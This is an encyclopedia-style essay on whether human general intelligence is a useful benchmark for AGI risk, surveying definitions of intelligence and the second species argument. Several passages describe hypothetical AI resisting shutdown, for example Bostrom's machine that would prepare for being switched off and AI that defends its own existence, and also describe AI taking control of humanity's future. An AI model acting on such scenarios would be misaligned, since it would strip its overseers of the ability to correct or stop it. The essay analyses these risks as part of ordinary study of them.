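# Human general intelligence as a benchmark for the risk from artificial general intelligence

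## How human intelligence is used to judge the risk from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task. Most writers add that it should match humans on most cognitive tasks. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building such systems, describes AGI as the stated goal of the leading AI companies and expects a catastrophe if they build AI smarter than humans this decade. In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over the future. Nobody has yet observed an AGI operating in the world, so people who want to estimate the danger look to humans, the only generally intelligent beings known to have reshaped a planet.

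The human record gives mixed guidance about the risk from AGI. More than eight billion people are alive, nearly all of them have general intelligence, and none of them could overpower the rest alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey. Together, though, people have changed the planet. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open pit in Utah, as examples. Chace, in *The road to superintelligence*, compares the eight billion humans with fewer than half a million chimpanzees and attributes the difference to intelligence. Forecasters who reason from what one person can do will therefore expect far less from an AGI than those who reason from what the species has done.

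Asking whether more intelligent machines would be more powerful only makes sense if intelligence and power are different things. Power here means the ability to bring about large changes in the world, against resistance if need be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and then having to accept that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A definition like that merges intelligence with power, so the claim that more intelligent machines would be more powerful is true by the meaning of the words and provides no information about machines.

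### Two uses of the comparison

People compare AI with humans for two purposes. One is to measure what a system can do, as when they say that it has reached "human level" on some task or set of tasks. The other is to find evidence of what such a system could cause, for which they point to the precedent of what humans have done to the world and to other species.

Comparing AI with human intelligence requires choosing which humans to compare it with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, choose the median person, and call a system AGI when it does about as well as that person on most cognitive tasks. Current systems already beat people at many things, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks by the time it reaches the median on most. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, instead compares systems with experts who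 have a fixed amount of time. A "1-minute AGI" beats most experts given one minute for a task such as answering questions about a short text, and a "1-month AGI" beats most experts given a month for a task such as founding a startup or supervising a large project. A system could pass the one-minute test years before the one-month test, and a headline about "human-level AI" might refer to either.

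*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. This seems right as a criticism of definitions, but it matters less in practice, since an employer can use the firm's own trained accountants as the reference point for judging a system.

Using humans as a precedent for the risk from AI doesn't require test scores. The best-known version is the second species argument, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lays out premise by premise: humans dominate other species through intelligence, so a more intelligent machine "species" could dominate humans. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses the same history differently. It argues that general intelligence endangers the species that has it, because no other biological strategy seems to have produced threats to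 its owner's own survival, and that AGI might repeat the pattern. This argument doesn't depend on human dominance over other species, but like the first, it relies on the single case of humans.

One can accept either use of the comparison and reject the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), written to accompany their book on AI and extinction, usually avoid both "human-level intelligence" and "AGI", because each phrase could mean several things. They let nothing hang on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence. Yet they rely heavily on the precedent. At some point, they argue, AI will probably achieve whatever it is that lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities. (They don't escape the human yardstick entirely, since by "superhuman AI" they mean a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest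 individual people.)

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecasts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a forecast that uses human ability as the benchmark. Six months earlier, Patel had denied that the skills AI systems were then gaining, such as coding, are closely tied to power: "The physicists are not running the world." These views are compatible, since someone can expect AI to outdo every physicist and still doubt that this alone would put it in charge.

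In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say it is not useful to think of AI as a humanlike intelligence, and they object to treating it as a separate species. They class it with electricity and the internet, as a tool that people and organisations can keep under control.

### One person, an organised group, or humanity

Anyone who compares AI with human intelligence also has to choose how many humans to compare it with and what equipment they have. This choice probably does more to determine the conclusion about risk than any test score. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* complains that people slide between "as intelligent as a modern educated human", "as intelligent as humanity" and as intelligent as some *Homo sapiens* picked at random from history.

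The benchmark could be the intelligence of one person. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in present-day America who can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes very little of this ability to his own brain. Much of it comes from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Much of the rest comes from institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles, such as a court, market, firm or state, through which people act together. If an AGI is one more mind of roughly human ability, it adds another Alice, or at best another Bob, to a world of eight billion people, which is no reason to expect a catastrophe.

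A mind somewhat above the human range would still be far less capable than a large group of people working together. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary intelligence, worked on it. Expecting a slightly superhuman machine to build better weapons than such a project overestimates the machine by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

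AI seems more alarming when it is compared to an organised group of people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and it can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. Amodei writes that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. A population that large is plausible, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. But the scenario increases numbers, talent and speed together, so it cannot show the effect of numbers alone. Fifty million ordinary people working at ordinary speed would have about the population of South Korea, and more than twenty countries are that size or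 larger.

Patel also reasons about groups, but reaches a less alarming conclusion. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel infers that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, and that no single AI will outthink the world. This may not be very reassuring, because a corporation with no humans in it would lack limits that human corporations have. Carlsmith notes that human corporations are more capable than individuals in some respects, but still depend on human abilities and, in important ways, follow human values.

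An AI system that at first runs as a single copy may later run as a very large number of copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for ten years, a budget that pays for one copy today would then pay for about a million. The savings would be smaller if most useful work came to need larger models, which they think is possible.

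AI can also be compared with humanity as a whole, including everything it has invented. Superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, but some writers define it by comparison with groups. Ngo typically has in mind a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, requiring the system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. That is some hundreds of thousands of person-years, or roughly one Manhattan Project on Grace's figures, though everyone in their test is an expert. Genewein and colleagues fix the year because human tools keep improving, and without a date the humans could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

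A superintelligence as Ngo defines it would win a contest with humans almost by definition, because it would outdo all of them together at everything that decides the contest. The remaining questions are whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would compete with humans at all.

On some tasks, the size of the group hardly matters. Grace imagines that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten. The first machine to solve a ten would be only slightly better than the best human, yet ahead of the entire species. This has now happened. The recent results that Genewein and colleagues list include AI proofs about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. Humans are still in charge despite these results. The dispute over AI risk depends largely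 on whether taking power is more like solving a hard theorem or more like running the Manhattan Project.

It may be impossible to measure a mind separately from its context. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, treat intelligence as a property of an agent together with its context, which may include language, technology and other agents. They argue that performance in one context generally does not carry over to another. On this view, a forecast about AGI has to state what the system can access (the internet, a bank account, a laboratory, a staff) as well as how intelligent it is.

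### From ability to catastrophe

Ability is only part of the risk, whichever comparison one picks. Amodei's "country" could take over the world *if it chose to*. An AI system that might choose badly is usually called misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable misaligned system would work against people trying to stop it. An obedient system can also do great harm in the wrong hands, and Amodei worries that terrorists or dictators might use the "country".

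*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that high cognitive performance alone does not establish a path to catastrophe. It also argues that a specialised system can create serious risks without scoring high on the human scale, if people deploy it widely or let it influence important decisions.

This is one reason people with similar expectations of AI's abilities disagree about the danger. MIRI expects disaster from smarter-than-human AI. Amodei also thinks such systems may be close, and calls misalignment a real risk, but denies that it is inevitable or even probable from first principles. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he put it at more than 10 per cent.

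Some published estimates concern how powerful AI could become, while others concern the harm it could do. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He separately estimates a 50 per cent chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

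### Four views

The literature contains roughly four views of what the human comparison implies. One is that humans rule the planet because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would threaten human control. Opponents answer that human power comes from culture and institutions, and that an AI system without access to these would be much weaker than its intelligence suggests. Others think that even machines no smarter than people would be dangerous, because their operators could run them in enormous numbers and at high speed. Still others would stop using human level to gauge danger and would instead watch for particular abilities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does with sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

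## What general intelligence means

The four views disagree about what general intelligence makes possible, and part of that disagreement is about what the term means. "The ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task" is a good enough definition for most conversations, but people can't use it to judge whether a chatbot has more general intelligence than a chimpanzee, or how much more would be dangerous. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed stricter definitions, and a system can meet one without meeting another.

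### The g factor

The oldest of these definitions comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explains the pattern.

To calculate g, a psychologist might give ten tests to a few hundred people. The psychologist puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), then calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum is the common factor, and each person's value on it is their g score. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.4, the ten weights would be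 equal and the factor would account for (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10, or 46 per cent, of the variation in the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the typical range for real tests is 40 to 60 per cent, and that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

Subtracting the average removes the absolute level of ability from a g score. If everyone's raw scores doubled, their g scores would stay the same. The average person scores zero, however able that person is. Researchers have found evidence of a common factor in mice too, but a mouse's g score compares it only with other mice and can't be placed on the human scale. For the same reason, it is meaningless to describe a machine as having "twice human g".

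Psychologists also disagree about whether g is a cause of test performance or only a summary of it. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In one rival theory, each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them. In another, abilities help each other grow. Both theories predict the same positive correlations between tests without a single underlying ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, compares g to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician could extract a "physical g", but nobody concludes that a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. The disagreement about g matters for AI because engineers could perhaps increase a single underlying ability directly. If g is only a summary, they could raise it only by improving the abilities it summarises.

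### A scale without people

A measure of machine intelligence that didn't depend on any population would need a different basis. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed dozens of definitions by psychologists and others, and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds with observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, but an intelligent agent would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

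The formal version adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
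- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

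The weights are needed because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, a sensible person would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

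A toy example with two agents, three environments and invented numbers shows how the sum works. One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and the rewards they earned. The other is a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else.

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, one of which always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
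| Two buttons, with payment for switching each turn | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.3. The chess program scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so the learner is about 300 times as intelligent on this measure. Legg and Hutter also rank a basic learning program above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

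The ranking depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with the rules of chess built in, chess might take a single bit to describe. Its weight would then be 1/2, and the chess program would win by 0.5 to 0.3. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of one bit doubles or halves a weight, so even a few bits can reverse a close ranking.

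Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore set out to build a practical test that approximates the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The formula needs weights to keep its infinite sum finite.

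No one knows where humans fall on this scale. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments. They are unsure about complicated ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human eyes and ears. They think some machine-learning programs might outscore people there.

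### How fast a system learns

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to leave people out of the definition of intelligence. He cites a theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, and argues that intelligence therefore always has a scope. He also argues that the only scope we know how to assess is the range of tasks that matter to humans. Human minds can handle a broad range of problems, but far from all of them. People can find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points on a map almost at a glance, but when psychologists asked for the *longest* route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

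Chollet mainly objects to confusing intelligence with skill. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

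Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to what it knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how different the final test is from the practice. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

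and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in its scope. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours and the other after a hundred, the first is more intelligent on this measure.

The procedure for measuring this has two phases. During training, the system practises and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned about the task. During evaluation, the skill program faces new situations on its own. For a game-playing AI, the skill program is the finished network, and the intelligent system is the whole process that trains it. To make the comparison with people fair, Chollet wants tests that assume only the knowledge infants seem to start with: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

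This definition uses humans as the reference point, but Chollet sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit. Machines look much worse on efficiency than on a test of skill, since a language model reads vastly more text than any person could. In 2019 he compared the neural networks of the day to a lookup table that matches each new case to the nearest old one. That comparison no longer fits the best systems, which have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. They may still score poorly on efficiency, because it is measured relative to experience and theirs is enormous.

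Whether efficiency is all that people mean by intelligence is also debatable. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. For example, a bright child may learn a new game faster than a retired judge, but most people would rather have the judge decide their court case.

### Adults as the yardstick

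Most recent definitions of AGI compare a system with adults. The best known is the Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It grades systems by performance and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. Under this framework, the chatbots of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

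The word "skilled" in the definition of the Competent level makes a large difference. Genewein and colleagues call a system AGI when it matches the median person, and they equate this with the Competent level. But the median adult, unlike the median radiologist, can't read a chest X-ray. A system could beat most people at most professional tasks while being worse than nearly everyone who does them for a living.

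Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the other half of the framework, the choice between narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they think generality comes in degrees and use five levels instead. A system that handles law, medicine and programming but not music or children is hard to classify as either narrow or general.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed successor. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system below the human median on even one faculty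 would struggle in at least some real situations.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do give an overall score. By their definition, an AGI has at least as broad a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult, and is at least as good at using them. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that sorts abilities into broad groups and narrower skills. Ten groups count for 10 per cent each, and 100 per cent signifies AGI. These are their scores for two OpenAI models, as of October 2025:

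| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

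Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Neither model could store new memories, so neither could recall a conversation with a user from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead because a system could reach 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. They also say that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice.

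The scale also has a ceiling. The mathematics questions stop at school and early university level, and GPT-5 gets all ten points, so a later system that proved famous open conjectures would score no higher. This is reasonable for testing whether a machine has all the abilities of an educated adult, but it is a poor way to find abilities that no adult has, which matter at least as much to anyone worried about danger.

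### Do AI models have a g of their own?

Comparing machines with people one ability at a time doesn't show whether machines that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Krakauer, at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for a common factor across AI models by treating the models as test-takers and public benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, mostly because older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the older ones. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

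A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the models' benchmark scores, far more than in humans. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, so Krakauer fitted a trend line to each benchmark by release date and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. The common factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and randomly reshuffling the scores almost never produced a factor as strong.

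The factor seems to have weakened over time. It explained 92 per cent of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise after they had all been building larger models on more data. Each group contained only seven models, so this is weak evidence of a decline. The figure for the newest models is lower still, at 64 per cent, but it comes from only four models tested on four benchmarks.

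Krakauer also removed the common factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that gains in one ability come with losses in another, but removing the factor may itself produce much of the pattern. If five tests contribute about equally to a factor, as these do, what remains of their scores must add up to roughly zero for each model, and five quantities of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

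This factor ranks AI models against each other, just as g ranks people. GPT-4 scores 58 on Krakauer's scale, a little over halfway between the weakest and strongest models in the sample. No humans took part, so this score can't be compared with the 27 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4. The models might also have looked much less uniform if the core set of tests had included remembering a conversation from the day before.

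### Intelligence in a situation

All of these definitions treat intelligence as a property of the test-taker. Barack and Jaegle instead attribute it to an agent together with its context. Krakauer comes close to this view, writing that testing a model without the search engine and calculator it normally uses is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

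Burnell and colleagues accept part of this and recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this approach has awkward results, since a person would become more intelligent when handed a calculator, and a test of historical memory would become a test of web search. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the human test-takers the same tools.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object more broadly that calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly praises it, so anyone who chooses the tasks for an AGI test is also choosing what to value. They favour Blair Attard-Frost's account, in which intelligence is good performance in a particular setting and the people measuring it help decide what counts as good.

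Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticize AGI research as individualistic in two senses. Researchers usually assume that intelligence belongs to a single person or system, and they usually test it alone, with nobody to work with or against. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues name the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an exception on the first point, because he compares machines with firms, academic communities and humanity as a whole as well as with individuals.

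The criticism that intelligence is treated as a property of lone individuals applies much more to the test by Hendrycks and colleagues than to Legg and Hutter's theory. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent can be anything that turns a history into actions, which could include a company, and the environment can contain other agents. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, understanding what other people believe counts for two points out of a hundred, and no task requires several systems, or a system and some people, to work together. Chollet remarks that markets, companies and science as an institution would meet many definitions of intelligence, but that people don't call them intelligent because they aren't humanlike enough. If such institutions did much of what humans have done to the planet, a test for lone individuals would miss much of the ability that the human precedent is supposed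 to demonstrate.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the assumption that intelligence is only a means to whatever goal an agent has. Legg and Hutter build this assumption into their definition, in which an agent pursues any reward it receives. On that view, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having would say that such a machine lacks part of it. But changing the definition wouldn't make the machine any safer, and people would just need a different word to describe the danger.

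### One system, several verdicts

Imagine a system called Desk that outperforms 95 per cent of skilled adults at most desk tasks. It needed thousands of human lifetimes of reading to reach that level. It learns unfamiliar games more slowly than a child does. It keeps nothing from one day to the next, although its makers have attached a searchable notebook for it to write in.

| Definition | Verdict on Desk | Reason |
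|---|---|---|
| The g factor | No verdict | A score needs a population to rank Desk in, and a rank among AI models says nothing about humans |
| Universal intelligence | Unknown | Nobody can compute the score, and slow learning in simple games would cost it heavily |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Low | Great skill, divided by an enormous amount of experience |
| Levels of AGI | Expert AGI, probably | It beats the 90th percentile on most tasks but not the 99th |
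| Burnell and colleagues | A profile with a dip | The notebook counts towards memory, but learning is probably below the human median |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 90%, so not AGI | The notebook hides the missing long-term memory without replacing it |

*Defining AI Agents* notes that, under the Levels framework, a general system should be able to learn new skills. The "probably" is there because people using the framework could disagree about whether Desk learns well enough.

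Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that they are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applied several families of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions that measure task performance supported the claim. Those in the style of Hendrycks and of Chollet did not, and definitions based on economic value gave no answer without data on how many workers the systems had replaced. One author chose the definitions and scores, but more facts about the systems seem unlikely to have produced agreement, because the definitions measure different things.

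Most of the definitions don't address whether Desk would be powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly treat this as a separate question, and list several kinds of AI that matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. These include AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can run cyberattacks on power grids and financial systems, and AI that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. Desk might fail their test for AGI and still be one of these kinds of AI.

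Learning efficiency has a more limited connection with power. For a fixed task, it hardly matters whether a system learned quickly or needed 45,000 years of practice. It matters when opponents can change the task, as the amateurs who beat OpenAI Five did. A system that could only use skills it already had would be vulnerable to people who kept surprising it, at least until its makers could retrain it.

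Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, includes some practical success in the definition. Chen compares six existing definitions and prefers the ability to predict, but adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, because prediction alone doesn't explain how an agent gains anything. For example, someone who foresees a stock-market crash but has no money to invest can't profit from the prediction.

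Universal intelligence comes closest to implying power, because it measures how much an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter say that agents with very high scores are "extremely powerful and general". But the measure gives complicated worlds so little weight that a high score guarantees little about success in our own. If a world with governments and markets takes 1,000 bits to describe, it contributes at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total. Two agents could then have the same score to 300 decimal places even though one thrives in that world and the other fails. An agent that learns well in simple worlds would probably learn well in complicated ones too, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

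The formula also doesn't imply that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Every agent starts each environment from the same position, so Stalin's success would count only to the extent that others in the same position would have done worse. Money, allies and public office belong to the environment rather than the agent. A high score therefore means an agent would make good use of many different positions. We can't infer from the score what position an AI system would start from, or whether people would let it keep what it gained.

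## The view that humans rule through intelligence, so smarter machines are a danger

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest gorillas have left to live in. The "gorilla problem" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent. Campanella (2024) explains that the name refers to events about ten million years ago, when the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to the lineage that led to humans. The two species share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. AI developers might likewise create machines that marginalise humanity, as the gorillas' ancestors produced the species that marginalised their descendants.

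Nick Bostrom uses chimpanzees to make a similar point about switching off a dangerous machine. In a 2015 passage that AI Impacts quotes, he asks why chimpanzees never flicked the off switch on humanity, since they had reasons to. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent machine would do this much better, so it would probably have prepared for someone trying to switch it off.

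### The argument in five steps

Both comparisons are versions of the second species argument, which has five steps when written out in full:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it.
2. Humans win these conflicts mainly because of their greater cognitive abilities.
3. AI will have greater cognitive abilities than humans.
4. AI will therefore take control of the future from humans.
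5. A future that AI controls will lose most of its value.

AI Impacts combines the last two steps, but separating them helps because someone can expect AI to take control without expecting the result to be terrible.

The argument's defenders rely on the comparison between humans and other apes to different degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it heavily. Their claim that AI will probably acquire whatever sets humans apart from chimpanzees doesn't depend on any particular definition of intelligence, but it gives no way to tell whether a machine has the crucial ability yet.

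Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named the second species argument. People control the world more than any other species does, he writes, because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually become better than people at the kinds of tasks that maintain this control. If they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo finds this version too vague and defends four more specific claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will be misaligned, and the AIs would gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident of the first claim and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals.

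Carlsmith relies least on the comparison with apes. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", although in 2024 he still often used it when he had only two sentences to explain AI risk. One of his reservations is that people will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution. He also concedes that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations. A single person without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He replies that AI systems can also form groups and invent technology, but admits that the argument might mislead people about how much of human dominance comes from individual intelligence.

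His main case for concern therefore rests on three properties of AI systems rather than on apes. The systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

### Elephants, moths and mice

Intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among other animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any clear sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which never controlled the fate of mice. Brain size doesn't predict dominance well either. Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the long-finned pilot whale, which has more than twice as many neurons as a human in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of complex thought.

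A defender can answer that intelligence brings little power until it reaches a threshold. Bostrom, in a passage that Vinding quotes, suggests that humans are probably the stupidest possible species capable of starting a technological civilisation. If so, elephants, chimpanzees and whales are all below the threshold, and we should expect their failure to dominate anyone.

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that two differences between humans and chimpanzees are "zero-to-one" steps, which humans have already taken and nobody can repeat. The first is from no symbolic language to a language that can express physics and history, and the second is from no cumulative technology to tools that each generation improves. Machines can extend both language and technology, but improving existing physics is a smaller change than going from no physics to some. Humans can also use economics and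 game theory to reason about minds unlike their own, which chimpanzees can't do about humans.

So anyone who uses a threshold to explain away the elephants needs a separate reason to think that more intelligence would bring control over others who have also crossed it. Carlsmith supplies part of that reason by listing the limits of the human brain. It has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run two billion cycles a second. Its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second, about a million times slower than light. These figures make it very likely that minds much better than ours are possible, but they don't show how much power the improvement would bring.

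Vinding suspects that on some tasks it isn't possible to do much better than the best humans. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A beginner might have a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion.

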